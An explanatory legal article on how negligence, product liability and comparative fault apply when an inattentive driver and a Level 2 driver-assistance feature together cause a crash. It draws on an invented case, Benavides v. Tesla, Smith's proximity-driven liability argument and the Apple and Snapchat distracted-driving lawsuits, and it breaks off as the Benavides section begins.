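# Liability when a human driver and an automated vehicle fail together

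## How driver and car share the task, and which legal tests apply

When a car with an automated driving feature crashes because its driver was not paying attention, the people it injures may have a claim against the driver, the carmaker, or both. The claim against the driver is usually for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The claim against the carmaker usually falls under product liability, the law on harm from defective products. In the United States, both are mainly matters of state law, and the rules differ by state.

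Claims against the driver and the maker can overlap when a car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises. Such a car is a human-in-the-loop system, meaning that its safety depends on someone who watches and steps in. People do this badly when the machine usually works because they become less vigilant, which researchers call automation complacency. A maker can therefore often foresee the driver's mistake, so injured people can argue that the mistake was partly due to a defect in the car.

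An invented crash shows how driver and car share the task. Mara is driving home on a two-lane country road at 50 mph, with her car's automated steering and speed control switched on. The maker tells owners in the manual to use the feature only on divided highways, but she can still switch it on here. A sensor in the steering column detects the small forces of a hand on the wheel. Twice on this trip it has detected none for too long, a chime has sounded, and Mara has tugged the wheel to silence it. Last week she ignored so many chimes that the feature shut off for the rest of the drive. She pulled over, restarted the car and had the feature working again within a minute.

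Now she turns to reach a bag on the back seat. After ten seconds without a hand on the wheel, a silent message appears on the dashboard. The chime would sound at twenty-five seconds, but at fourteen seconds the car, still doing 50, hits Tom, who is changing a tyre at the edge of the lane. Tom survives but has losses of $1 million. Engineers later examine the car and find that every part worked as specified.

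### What each level asks of the driver

The usual vocabulary comes from an engineering standard, SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Only Levels 2 and 3 matter much for a crash like Mara's, because at those levels a feature controls steering and speed but still needs a person.

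Mara's car has a Level 2 feature, which SAE calls partial driving automation. Most people call it driver assistance, but that is SAE's name for Level 1. The human must watch the road throughout. According to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a person is driving whenever such a feature is on, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". This applies however capable the feature is. Motoring journalist Nico DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (November 2026) describes a Mercedes system that can take a car through city streets from start to destination. Mercedes still classes it as Level 2, so the driver has to pay attention, keep hands on the wheel and take over when needed.

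Level 3 is conditional automation, in which the feature drives by itself in set conditions and the human has to drive when the feature issues a takeover request (SAE International, 2022). *Automated Driving*, an early summary of the levels by SAE International, calls this a "request to intervene", meaning a notice that the person should promptly begin or resume driving. If Mara's car had been a Level 3 car in conditions that suited it, reaching for the bag would have been within the role its designers gave her. The argument after the crash would then be about whether a request came, how early it came, and whether someone with her head turned could have perceived it.

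Each feature also has an operational design domain, the roads and conditions its engineers designed it for. For Mara's car, that is divided highways. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, treats a developer's statement of level and domain as a promise to the public about what the feature can do. There is a dispute about who must keep the car inside the domain. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash, Tesla argued that at Level 2 the driver determines when it is appropriate to use the system, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The plaintiffs answered that a car able to work outside its domain is badly designed.

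The levels do not settle that dispute. SAE International defines a person's role by what the system is designed for them to do, regardless of what they actually do, so a driver who neglects to watch the road is still the driver. This definition makes Mara the driver but does not determine whether the maker built a sensible car for drivers who sometimes behave as she did. SAE also excludes automatic emergency braking from the levels because it intervenes only briefly, and Tom could complain about the braking separately from the steering.

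Driver monitoring means the sensors and software that estimate whether the driver is attentive, usually from force on the steering wheel or from a camera. These signals are only a stand-in for attention. Mara's sensor could detect that no hand was on the wheel but not where she was looking, so a tug from someone staring at a phone would have passed. A lockout is the temporary loss of driver assistance after repeated inattention warnings; the Benavides court record calls it a "strikeout". Mara lost a minute at the roadside because of her lockout. The signs of inattention that a car collects may also expand what its maker owes people like Tom, but the ordinary tests come first.

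### When nothing breaks

The engineers found nothing wrong with Mara's car, but it may still have been legally defective. In *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2017) distinguishes technical failure from legal defect. A tyre that explodes has failed, but it may have had no defect when the maker sold it, and the owner may have neglected it or driven it past its useful life. A design can also be defective even if no component breaks or wears out.

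Two of Smith's examples show how hard it can be to separate the driver's role from the design's. The first is pedal misapplication. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, attributed many cases of unintended acceleration to drivers who pressed the wrong pedal. But somebody also decided to put the accelerator close to the brake, or at least to keep the traditional arrangement, in which both pedals are out of sight and only a foot can work them. The second is drunk driving, which generally requires both a person who decides to drive drunk and a car without an alcohol interlock, a device that keeps an intoxicated person from driving it.

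Smith offers these only as observations about causes and says they are not meant to diminish the driver's role. Few people would say that every car without an interlock is defective. A design choice that helped cause a crash is a defect only if it fails one of the legal tests below.

Still, the distinction is important. In an NHTSA analysis that Smith cites, the failure or degradation of a vehicle component was the last event in the causal chain in only 2% of crashes. If makers were liable only for broken parts, they would seldom be liable for a crash in which a driver looked away.

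Besides bad design and bad warnings, US law recognises manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from what the maker intended. Tom has no such claim, since Mara's car was built as its maker intended. According to the law firm WSHB, the plaintiffs in *Benavides* lost their manufacturing claim because they offered no evidence that the car departed from Tesla's intended design. A finding in Tom's favour on a design defect would concern every car of the same model, since they all share the design.

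### Negligence and strict liability

To win his negligence claim against Mara, Tom has to show that she owed him a duty, that she breached it by acting unreasonably, and that the breach proximately caused him harm. ("Proximately" means closely enough connected for the law to count it.) She took her eyes off the road for fourteen seconds at 50 mph, which leaves little room to argue that she acted reasonably. Tom could also sue the maker in negligence. That trial would focus on the company's conduct: what its engineers knew, what they tested, and whether a careful company would have chosen twenty-five seconds for the chime.

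Under strict liability Tom does not have to prove that anybody at the company was careless. The Florida court listed five things that a plaintiff must prove in a design case:

- there is a product;
- the defendant produced it;
- it was defective, or created an unreasonably dangerous condition;
- the defect or condition proximately caused the injury;
- the plaintiff suffered an injury.

The defect must have existed both while the maker still had the product and at the time of the accident. Tom can easily meet this requirement if the chime timing was part of the original design.

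How much less Tom has to prove under strict liability depends on the kind of defect. Smith explains that for a manufacturing defect, the maker may have to pay even if its production process was reasonable. For a design defect, the plaintiff generally has to show that the design was unreasonable, and for a warning defect, that the information was unreasonable. So Tom would still have to prove much of what negligence requires, except that the court would assess the design rather than the designers' conduct.

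Product claims are also harder to win. Smith collected about a decade of verdicts from a commercial database. In motor vehicle cases involving a death, defendants won 64% of the product liability verdicts and 38% of the negligence verdicts. When plaintiffs won, the median award was $5 million in the product cases and $2 million in the negligence cases. Smith treats the data as rough, since some cases are almost certainly miscoded, and suspects that the cost of litigating a product claim discourages people with smaller injuries from pursuing one. Tom's lawyer would have to pay experts to take the monitoring system apart before knowing whether the claim was any good.

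### Duty and defect

A court must first find that the maker owed Tom a duty of care. Car makers' duty in designing their cars is rarely in doubt. Smith quotes a 1968 federal appeals court decision, which held that a car maker can foresee collisions, whether or not the user is at fault, and must take reasonable care to design for them. Tom may still be owed a duty even though he neither bought nor used the car. The Florida court noted that courts in the state regularly allow failure-to-warn claims by people who did not use the product, and cited the case of a woman who sued a paint manufacturer over fumes after painters mixed its paint at her workplace.

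The type of claim can affect the outcome. The same court dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented its system because, according to WSHB, Tesla did not owe the injured people the direct duty that such a claim requires. The design and warning claims went to trial and ended in a $243 million verdict, which the judge refused to overturn in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Next comes defect, and for design there are two tests. Florida plaintiffs may use either or both. Under the consumer-expectations test, Tom's lawyer works through these points:

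- Was Mara using the car as intended, or at least in a way the maker could reasonably foresee?
- How safe would an ordinary consumer expect the car to be in that use?
- Was it less safe than that?

Drivers switch such features on wherever they will work, and they look away, so Tom would probably win the first point. The main dispute would be over the second. Tom's lawyer would cite the feature's name, the advertising, and the fact that it switched on normally on a country road. The maker would reply that every licensed driver knows to watch the road and that no sensible buyer expects the car to make up for fourteen seconds of not looking. Jurors would have to decide what ordinary people believe about a product that many of them have never used.

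The risk-utility test, which Smith calls the more common one, needs less guesswork about beliefs and more engineering:

- Did the design carry a foreseeable risk of harm?
- Was there a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced or avoided that risk?
- Did leaving it out make the car not reasonably safe?

Tom's expert can offer several alternatives, any one of which would be enough. The chime could sound at ten seconds, the car could slow down when nobody responds, the feature could be unavailable on roads outside its domain, or a lockout could last a week. Smith observes that when the alternative is a few changed lines of code, its cost may be close to zero.

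That is true of the programming, but earlier chimes also mean more false alarms, and annoyed drivers may switch the feature off or learn to fool the sensor. The maker would make this argument, with some merit. It might also argue that its system prevents more crashes than it causes. Smith, writing about cars that drive themselves, expects that argument to fail because the test is whether a reasonable change would have prevented this particular injury. The tens of thousands of injuries that a system may have prevented elsewhere are generally irrelevant. The same reasoning seems to apply to driver assistance.

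Both tests limit the maker's liability. The Florida court repeated the settled rule that a maker does not insure the public against every foreseeable accident with its products, and that a design need not be the safest possible. Tom has to show that the car was unreasonably dangerous, and in Florida he needs expert testimony to do it.

A product with a sound design can still be defective because of what its maker told people, or failed to tell them. For failure to warn the list is:

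- Did the maker have a duty to warn of this danger at all?
- Was the warning inadequate?
- Did the inadequacy proximately cause the injury?
- Did the plaintiff in fact suffer an injury from the product?

The duty to warn disappears if the danger is obvious or the user already knows of it. Mara's car maker would argue that the danger of driving without looking is obvious. Tesla made that argument in *Benavides*, but the Florida court thought the relevant danger was that of relying on the system to avoid a collision, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether that danger was obvious.

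An adequate warning must make the possible consequences apparent, such as serious injury or death, and be strong enough to make a reasonable person take care. Under the Florida cases, "Keep your hands on the wheel" is an instruction rather than a warning, because it leaves out what could happen if the driver doesn't. The silent message on Mara's dashboard also left out the consequences and, worse, she was facing away from it.

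Suppose the warnings in the manual are clear, but Mara never opened it. Under Florida law, a person who has not read a warning usually cannot blame its wording, since better wording would have gone unread too. An exception applies if the maker's own failing kept the person from reading it, for instance by making the text hard to get at. Any claim Tom bases on the manual therefore depends on what Mara read, although he had no say in it. His case would be stronger if it relied on the dashboard message and the late chime instead.

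### Misuse and causation

Mara broke the maker's instructions by using the feature on the wrong kind of road and by not watching. The maker may still be liable, because the tests cover foreseeable use as well as intended use, including misuse that a maker should expect and take into account. WSHB, writing for companies defending such cases, expects plaintiffs to keep presenting weak monitoring and use outside the design domain as foreseeable misuse rather than as pure operator error.

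Nobody has drawn a sharp line around what counts as foreseeable. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* argued that makers have a duty to guard against "foreseeable carelessness", but the court sent the case to a jury without adopting that phrase as a rule. Mara's lapse is easy to foresee, given that the maker installed a sensor to detect it. A driver who straps a weight to the wheel to imitate a hand is harder to classify because the cheating is deliberate, though a maker that has seen many drivers do it can hardly call it unforeseeable.

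Then Tom has to connect the defect to his injury:

- Would he have escaped the injury, or some of it, if the car had not had the defect?
- Was the defect a substantial factor in bringing the injury about?
- Did something so extraordinary come in between that it should relieve the maker altogether?

The standard of proof is "more likely than not." The Florida court noted that a mere possibility is not enough, and that the judge must find for the defendant if the probabilities are evenly balanced.

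If the chime had sounded earlier, at ten seconds, Mara would have had four seconds, or about 290 feet, which on a dry road is enough to look up, react and stop with a little to spare. But she had already silenced two chimes on that trip with a tug at the wheel, and the maker would argue that she would have done the same again. Her history suggests that one more chime would have achieved little, but also that the maker should not have been relying on chimes. Tom's lawyer might therefore prefer the alternative in which the feature refuses to start on that road. The maker could reply that people reach for bags in ordinary cars too. Tom would then need evidence that Mara turned round because she thought the car would cope, which brings the argument back to automation complacency.

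The last item on the list is a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the chain of causation and frees whoever acted earlier from liability. The maker would argue that Mara's inattention was a superseding cause, or that she was the only real cause. Neither argument is likely to end the case before a jury hears it. An injury may have several proximate causes, and the Florida court, quoting the state's supreme court, said that an act need not be the exclusive or even the primary cause. The *Benavides* plaintiffs argued that a driver's reliance on the system would free the maker only if it was "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre". Mara's fourteen seconds fall far short of that standard. *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a Marquette Law School comment on the order, concludes that the court largely rejected the theory that the driver alone was to blame.

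### Dividing the loss

Suppose the jury finds the car defective and assigns 70% of the fault to Mara and 30% to the maker. Comparative fault rules convert these percentages into damages, and they have two separate parts.

When claimants are themselves partly at fault, pure comparative fault reduces their compensation by their share of the fault, however large that share is. Modified comparative fault reduces it in the same way, but claimants get nothing once their share reaches 50% in some states or exceeds 50% in others. A few states keep an older rule under which any fault at all can defeat a negligence claim.

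States also differ in how much a claimant can collect from each defendant. In some, each defendant pays only its own percentage of the award. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the whole award from any one defendant, who can then try to recover the others' shares from them. Some states apply joint and several liability only to defendants whose share of the fault passes a threshold, which a manufacturer found 30% at fault might not reach.

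The table shows what the maker pays on a $1 million loss, first if the loss is Tom's and then if it is Mara's, supposing she was the one badly hurt. In the first two rows, each defendant pays only its own share.

| Rule | Bystander, 0% at fault, collects from the maker | Driver, 70% at fault, collects from the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Modified comparative fault | $300,000 | $0 |
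| Joint and several liability | up to $1,000,000 | $300,000 in a pure state, $0 in a modified one |

Tom's position is the same in the first two rows because he did nothing wrong, so the cut-off does not apply to him. For Mara, the cut-off determines whether she recovers anything. Joint and several liability does not help her, because she is the only party at fault besides the maker. The maker of a design that a jury has found defective can therefore owe a million dollars to a bystander but nothing to the driver.

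The third row makes the most difference when the driver has little money. Suppose Mara has $50,000 of liability insurance and no savings. If each defendant pays only its own share, Tom gets $300,000 from the maker and $50,000 from Mara's insurer, which leaves him $650,000 short. Under joint and several liability, the maker also covers the shortfall, and its claim against Mara is nearly worthless. Smith describes a similar case, in which a careless driver with minimal insurance runs a stop sign and hits a highly automated car. The injured passengers sue the automated car's maker because the car didn't take evasive action. Smith writes that they might collect some or even all of their damages from the maker, even if the jury puts most of the fault on the careless driver.

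All these figures are for compensation. Punitive damages, which a jury may add to punish and deter, depend on how badly the defendant behaved. In Florida, WSHB explains, a plaintiff must make a preliminary showing of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, a threshold the state's courts have likened to criminal recklessness. Tom would need evidence that the maker knew drivers like Mara were ignoring the chimes and that it consciously disregarded the danger to people like him.

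## Whether knowing more about the user creates a larger duty

Before Mara's car hit Tom, it had recorded fourteen seconds without a hand on the wheel, two silenced chimes on the same trip, and a lockout the week before. Carmakers used to learn how people drove their cars mostly from complaints and lawsuits, after the harm was done. *Proximity-Driven Liability* (Smith, 2013) argued that companies that learn more about their users, and learn it sooner, could also owe a larger duty, even to strangers like Tom.

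Smith uses "proximity" to mean a seller's information about, access to and control over its products, the people who use them and how they use them. The maker of Mara's car would have information if the car sent its lockout records to the company, access if the company could put a message on her dashboard, and control if it could change the chime timing or withdraw the feature by remote update.

The argument that knowing more about the user creates a larger duty has three steps. First, more information makes more misuse foreseeable, and the tests for a defect cover foreseeable misuse. Second, access and control make precautions easier to take. Judges weigh the burden of a precaution when they decide whether a duty exists, and jurors weigh it again when they decide whether the defendant met that duty, so an easy precaution can count against the maker twice. Third, a company that can still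 reach its product after the sale can no longer use the traditional excuse for doing nothing, that the product is out of its control.

A company that knows more about its users may also owe a duty to more people. American law generally doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger, however easy the rescue, unless they put the stranger in danger. But a drone maker might see from location data that one of its aircraft regularly passes over a school, and it would then struggle to argue that an injury to a pupil was unforeseeable. Smith also asks, without answering, whether a company that profits from its customers' data should have to use that data to protect them from harm that only the company can predict.

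### Design, warnings, updates and enabling

Suppose the maker of Mara's car learns in March, from cars on the road, that drivers silence the chime with a tug on the wheel and go back to their phones. That misuse is foreseeable for every car it sells from April on. Tom would have a stronger design claim if Mara bought her car in June than if she had bought an identical one in January. Smith accepts this odd result as a consequence of tying defects to foreseeability, and looks to duties after the sale to help someone hit by a car sold in January.

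One such duty is to warn. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that many courts follow, makes sellers liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. It sets four conditions:

- the seller is aware of a serious danger in the product, or ought to be;
- the seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk;
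- a warning can reach them, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The drafters meant these conditions to be limits. They thought constantly monitoring products in the field would usually be too burdensome for a company, and they assumed that it would have to trace owners through old sales records. A car that sends data to its maker and has a screen facing the driver largely removes both difficulties. The second condition is the hard one in Mara's case, because a driver who has silenced dozens of chimes almost certainly knows that she should watch the road. She may still not know that the feature can fail to stop for a person at the edge of the lane, and the company could warn her about that. According to Smith, more than thirty states have adopted some version of post-sale duties.

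Courts have been much less willing to make sellers update what they have sold. One court feared that such a duty would turn makers into insurers, guaranteeing that old products always met current safety standards. Smith sees two ways round this. First, a software update might count as a new sale, so that a jury would judge the June version of the chime by what the company knew in June. Second, the duty might follow from the maker's continuing control over the product. The three leading cases that recognised a duty to update came from aviation, where makers go on advising their customers about maintenance and operation long after delivery. A carmaker that can change a chime overnight has at least as much control. The duty might, however, discourage companies from building cars that they can update remotely. Smith tentatively answers that the lack of remote updating could itself become a design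 defect.

Enabling means creating the conditions for someone else's wrong. Its most established form is negligent entrustment. Under that rule, a person who controls something dangerous, usually a car or a gun, must not let someone they know to be incompetent use it. In one case, a court found that a woman who financed a relative's car, knowing that he was an alcoholic who could not lawfully drive, owed a duty to the person he injured. In another, the duty fell on a service station whose employees pumped petrol for a visibly drunk driver.

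Ordinary sellers usually escape such claims because they give up control of a product when they sell it. Smith points out that a company offering a subscription or licence does not fully give up control. If the manufacturer can switch off Mara's feature at any time, leaving it on starts to resemble lending her the car every day. This is the least settled part of the argument, and some scholars deny that "enabling" is a single legal category.

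### Three kinds of knowledge

A maker can know that drivers in general become inattentive, that a particular driver has a record of inattention, or that a driver is inattentive right now. Each kind of knowledge supports different precautions.

General knowledge here means knowing that drivers can become complacent when they rely on automation. A maker can know this before it sells its first car, and it is a reason to put precautions in every car, such as an earlier chime or a camera. It doesn't justify treating Mara differently from any other buyer.

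Mara's record gives such a reason. George McGee, the driver in *Benavides*, also had a history of lockouts. The maker can use these records to reserve its more irritating precautions for drivers who seem to need them. Mara might get earlier chimes, or a lockout that lasts a month instead of a minute. But her record can only help predict her behavior, and she may be watching the road well today.

A live signal, such as ten seconds with no hand on the wheel, is evidence of what the driver is doing at that moment. It supports an alarm, a gradual slowdown or a stop, but it loses its value almost at once. No employee could have read the signal and acted in the four seconds Tom had left, so the response had to be in the software already. A claim based on the signal is therefore mostly an ordinary design claim about what the engineers programmed the car to do with it, even though this looks like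 the most damning knowledge a company could have.

If Mara's lockout history sits in her car's memory and nobody at the company ever sees it, it is uncertain whether the maker knows about it. Smith concedes that the relationship among acquiring data, analysing them and knowing something "is not entirely clear". He imagines a credit card company whose customer spends $60 at a tavern and tries to buy petrol ten minutes later. The customer pays regularly for alcohol treatment on the same card, has just entered the wrong postcode three times, and is posting incoherent messages about driving to an account that the company follows. Anyone who saw all this together would conclude that the customer was driving drunk, but perhaps nobody has seen it together.

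Criminal courts have sometimes treated a company's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge, as a judge instructed the jury to do in one prosecution of a bank. Even under this broad approach, an employee must know each piece of information. The memory in Mara's car doesn't count as an employee, so the maker probably has no actual knowledge of data that never leave the car.

How much that hurts Tom depends on his claim. It hardly matters for a design claim, because the engineers who programmed the lockout obviously foresaw drivers who would trigger it, and the car could count its own lockouts without reporting them to anyone. For a post-sale warning claim, Tom can argue that the maker reasonably should have known. It matters most for punitive damages and for negligent entrustment, where some states require knowledge that the user was incompetent.

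### What a lockout costs and saves

An example with invented numbers shows the value of a driver's record. Suppose a long lockout costs a driver $1,500 a year in lost benefit, mainly comfort and rest on long drives. Suppose it also halves the expected crash loss, meaning the average yearly cost of that driver's crashes to everyone they hurt. Finally, suppose that with the feature available, this loss is $1,000 a year for an average driver and $10,000 for a driver with repeated lockouts.

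| Per driver, per year | Average driver | Driver with repeated lockouts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected crash loss with the feature | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Loss that a long lockout averts | $500 | $5,000 |
| Benefit the driver loses | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Net gain | –$1,000 | +$3,500 |

The lockout breaks even at an expected loss of $3,000. It fails the cost test for the average driver, whose expected loss is below that amount, and easily passes for the other driver, whose expected loss is well above it.

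Suppose five out of a hundred drivers have repeated lockouts. A maker that can't identify those five must lock out everybody or nobody. Locking out everybody costs $150,000 and averts $72,500 of crash losses, so a reasonable maker would not do it. A maker with the records can lock out just the five, which costs $7,500 and averts $25,000. The records make an otherwise unreasonable precaution reasonable, which is Smith's point. The net gain is $17,500, or $175 per car, so it would be worth spending up to that much per car each year to keep the records, and Mara's car already counts her ignored chimes.

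Drivers may not ask for this. Mara would lose $1,500 worth of comfort, while much of the $5,000 saving is harm avoided for other people. If her own share of the saving were $1,000, she would be better off refusing. Smith calls it "somewhat perverse" to let a car buyer decide how much safety strangers should have.

All of this assumes that Mara's expected crash loss falls by half when she drives for herself. She still has to drive home after a lockout, and if she reaches for bags and reads messages just as often without the feature, her expected loss may stay at $10,000. The lockout would then prevent no crash losses and take away $1,500 in benefit. It could even increase her crash losses, because a car that nobody is steering leaves its lane quickly. If her expected loss in manual driving were $12,000, the lockout would add $2,000 in crash losses to the $1,500 in lost benefit. It passes the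 cost test only if her expected loss in manual driving is below $8,500.

So the case for a lockout depends less on how careless Mara is than on how much more careless the feature makes her. Her record is poor evidence of that, because it covers only her driving with the feature on. Automation complacency gives some reason to expect a difference, because a driver who has to steer also has to look at the road. A camera that also ran during manual driving could measure the difference, but a steering sensor could not, because a manual driver's hands are on the wheel whether or not her eyes are on the road.

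The wider debate involves the same uncertainty. In the later article on automated driving, Smith raises the possibility, without predicting it, that liability costs could make these systems more expensive and slow their adoption, leading to crashes that the systems would have prevented.

In Tom's lawsuit, the maker would say that Mara could have hit him just as easily while driving manually. Tom's lawyer might do better to propose a change that leaves the feature on, so that the argument doesn't depend on how Mara drives manually. For example, the car could chime earlier for drivers with a record, or slow down when the driver doesn't respond to the chime.

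### Two phones without a lockout

Smith wrote before courts had much chance to test any of this. Some of the best tests since then have involved phones. In 2008 Apple applied for a patent on a mechanism that would disable functions such as texting while the user was driving. Apple wrote in the application that teenagers understood the danger and texted anyway, and that the police were unlikely to stop them. Apple left the mechanism out of the iPhone 5 and the iPhone 6 Plus. People injured by drivers using those phones sued Apple, and two appeals courts rejected their claims within four days of each other in December 2018.

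On Christmas Eve 2014, Garrett Wilhelm was using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, while driving on a Texas interstate. At highway speed, he hit a car that had stopped because of police activity ahead. The crash killed five-year-old Moriah Modisette and badly injured her parents and sister. The family sued Apple in California. A trial court dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in *Modisette et al. v. Apple Inc* (2018).

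The judges found that the foreseeability of such crashes, moral blame and the goal of preventing future harm all favoured a duty, but that two other factors outweighed them. The first was the loose connection between the phone's design and the injuries. Apple had made a product that Wilhelm could use at the wheel, but maps, radios and cups of coffee can also distract a driver, and "[n]othing that Apple did induced Wilhelm's reckless driving". The second was the burden on phone makers and the public. California allows drivers to use hands-free phones and to tap or swipe a mounted one, so a compulsory lockout would have blocked uses that the law permits.

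The family's strict liability claim also failed, although it did not require a duty of care. The California Court of Appeal accepted that a lockout would have prevented the crash, but held that the link between the design and the crash was too weak to make the design a proximate cause.

In the second crash, in Texas in 2013, Ashley Kubiak looked down at a text message on her iPhone 5, looked up too late and hit another vehicle. The crash killed two adults and left a child paraplegic. A court convicted Kubiak of criminally negligent homicide. The victims' representatives argued that an incoming message sets off an "unconscious and automatic, neurobiological compulsion" to respond, and that the phone was therefore a cause of the crash.

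In *Meador v. Apple, Incorporated* (2018), the Fifth Circuit refused to accept this theory because, as a federal court applying Texas law, it would not extend that law to a kind of cause that no Texas court had recognised. *Meador* is therefore weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears. The judges noted that large companies can usually move such cases to federal court, where judges are reluctant to adopt new theories, so state courts may seldom get the chance to consider them.

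They also found an analogy that fits Mara better than it fits Kubiak. In Texas, a bar may be liable for what a drunk customer does after leaving. When the state's supreme court recognised that duty in 1987, it applied to sellers who knew, or should have known, that the customer was intoxicated, so liability depended on information about a particular customer on a particular night. Apple had no comparable information. A phone can detect that it is moving at 70 mph, but it may be in a passenger's hands or on a train (Fortune, 2016). The sensor in Mara's car detects that the driver's own hands are off the steering wheel.

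FindLaw reported that Apple later announced a driving mode for iOS 11. The Modisettes wanted to add to their complaint a similar change that let users block notifications. This did not save the case, because a lack of alternative designs was not the problem with it.

### Snapchat's speed filter

Snapchat, a photo-sharing app, used to have a "Speed Filter" that printed the user's current speed on a picture. On a September night in 2015, Christal McGee, a different McGee from the driver in *Benavides*, accelerated past 100 mph with three passengers in her car. According to the complaint, she told them she wanted to post the number. She hit Wentworth Maynard's car at about 107 mph and severely injured him. Maynard and his wife sued McGee and Snap, the company that makes Snapchat.

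The courts spent years deciding whether the Maynards' case against Snap could proceed. The trial court first dismissed it under Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many claims over what their users post. The Georgia Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Maynard et al. v. Snapchat, Inc* (2018). The trial court then dismissed the case again, finding that Snap owed the Maynards no duty and had not proximately caused the crash. A divided appeals court agreed that Snap owed no duty, reasoning that a manufacturer need not design its product to guard against someone else's intentional and wrongful misuse.

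In March 2022 the Supreme Court of Georgia rejected that exception in *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.* Under Georgia law, a maker must use reasonable care in choosing among designs to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks. Deliberate misuse by a third party can make a risk less foreseeable or break the causal chain, but it does not automatically cancel the duty. The court held that the Maynards had alleged enough by claiming that Snap knew people were driving at 100 mph or more with the filter as part of "a game", had designed its products to encourage this, and knew of at least one earlier crash. The court also treated Snap's warning not to "Snap and drive" as a sign that it had foreseen the danger.

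The judges reasoned much as Smith does about updates. The Maynards had alleged that Snapchat kept installing new versions on users' phones, so they might be able to show that Snap kept releasing the filter after it had learned how people were using it. On this view, each new version gives the company another chance to design with what it has learned since the last one.

The Georgia Court of Appeals then took up proximate cause in *Maynard et al. v. Snapchat, Inc* (2023). It held that a jury could find that the filter had helped cause the crash, given what McGee said in the car. Her wrongdoing would not free Snap from liability if Snap could reasonably have expected it. Bloomberg Law's *Snap Must Face Lawsuit Blaming Speed Filter for Crash Injuries* (2023) mentioned a parallel suit in California by parents who blamed the filter for their sons' deaths. Snap removed the filter in June 2021,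 according to the plaintiffs' lawyers quoted in ABA Journal's *Snapchat may be liable for speed filter used by teen before crash*.

The Georgia courts took the allegations as true and decided only whether the case could continue, so they did not establish that the filter was defective. Both they and the judges in *Modisette* thought that harm was foreseeable, or might be. The cases differed mainly over inducement, because the Maynards alleged that Snap had given people a reason to speed, whereas Apple's phone was one distraction among many.

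Driver assistance seems to fall between the two. Carmakers don't reward drivers for looking away, but a system that steers well for hours gives the driver a reason to think that looking away is safe, which a phone does not. Evidence of automation complacency would therefore help Tom show that the feature encouraged Mara's lapse. None of the phone plaintiffs relied on the driver's own record. *Maynard* rests on what Snap knew about its users in general, so it supports Tom's design claim but doesn't settle whether Mara's lockouts strengthen it.

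### Ignorance, privacy and control

If Mara's record helps Tom's lawyer, the company's lawyer may advise against keeping one. A rule that increases liability with knowledge appears to reward makers for not learning about their users.

The objection is weak for general knowledge. The *Restatement*'s design test usually assumes that a maker knew the risks of foreseeable use. Smith explains that this removes the cost of discovering a risk from the comparison, leaving only the cost of fixing it. A maker gains little from ignorance if the jury will assume that it knew. A plaintiff can also argue that leaving out a monitoring system was a bad design choice.

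The objection has more force for individual records. Smith's main reply is the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats deliberately avoiding confirmation of a probable wrong as equivalent to knowing about it. The US Supreme Court applied the doctrine in a 2011 patent case but held that reckless indifference was not enough. Whether it applies in injury cases remains uncertain. Smith suggests that a company might be willfully blind if its car lets the driver temporarily switch off speed reporting. A company that simply never collected lockout counts from its cars probably would not be.

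Smith also expects companies to collect data so they can sell subscriptions, restrict a feature to roads where it has performed well, and predict their legal costs more accurately. Liability might then lead makers to monitor more closely. This is plausible for data about cars and roads, which help a company improve its product, but less so for a file on Mara's bad habits, which is awkward for a company to keep unless it intends to act on it.

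Privacy is a reason to limit what a carmaker knows about a driver. She may not want the company to keep a history of where she looked, and European Union law restricts the retention of monitoring data. Smith acknowledges that a company may be acting reasonably when it declines to collect or analyse certain data, and that his claim about cheap warnings holds only if the loss of privacy is not counted. Keeping the lockout count inside the car avoids much of the problem, since the software can lengthen Mara's next lockout without anyone at the company learning her name. But the maker then learns nothing from her case that might help other drivers, and unless the car can tell who is driving, her lockouts also apply to her husband.

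The remaining objection is that the law seldom requires one person to control another. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor quoted by Fortune, thought texting while driving was a very good case for holding the person who misuses the phone directly liable. Two Georgia justices dissented in *Maynard*, objecting that companies would effectively have to design products that nobody could use to commit crimes, as summarized in Legal Newsline's *Snapchat facing liability for car accident thanks to speed filter*.

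The majority replied that the Maynards had not asked Snap to control McGee, only to design its own product with reasonable care. Justice Colvin added in an opinion that juries can divide fault between user and maker, which limits the maker's liability. Three justices who agreed with the result declined to join that part of the opinion. They observed that a company may have to pay for years of litigation even if it eventually wins.

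The distinction between designing a product and controlling a person is clear for a speed filter, which Snap could remove for everyone, but less clear for a lockout aimed at one driver. If engineers program the software before the sale so that any driver with five lockouts loses the feature for a month, that rule is part of the design and *Maynard* supports Tom. If an employee reads Mara's file a year later and has to decide whether to withdraw a feature she paid for, the claim looks much more like negligent entrustment, and Tom would need a court willing to accept the least settled part of Smith's argument.

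## Benavides v. Tesla: a distracted driver, a record of misuse and a bystander's death

The crash behind *Benavides* closely resembles Tom's invented one. A driver looked away while his car steered itself on a road where the maker had told owners not to use the feature, and the car had already recorded months of similar lapses. Unlike the phone cases, *Benavides* reached a jury.

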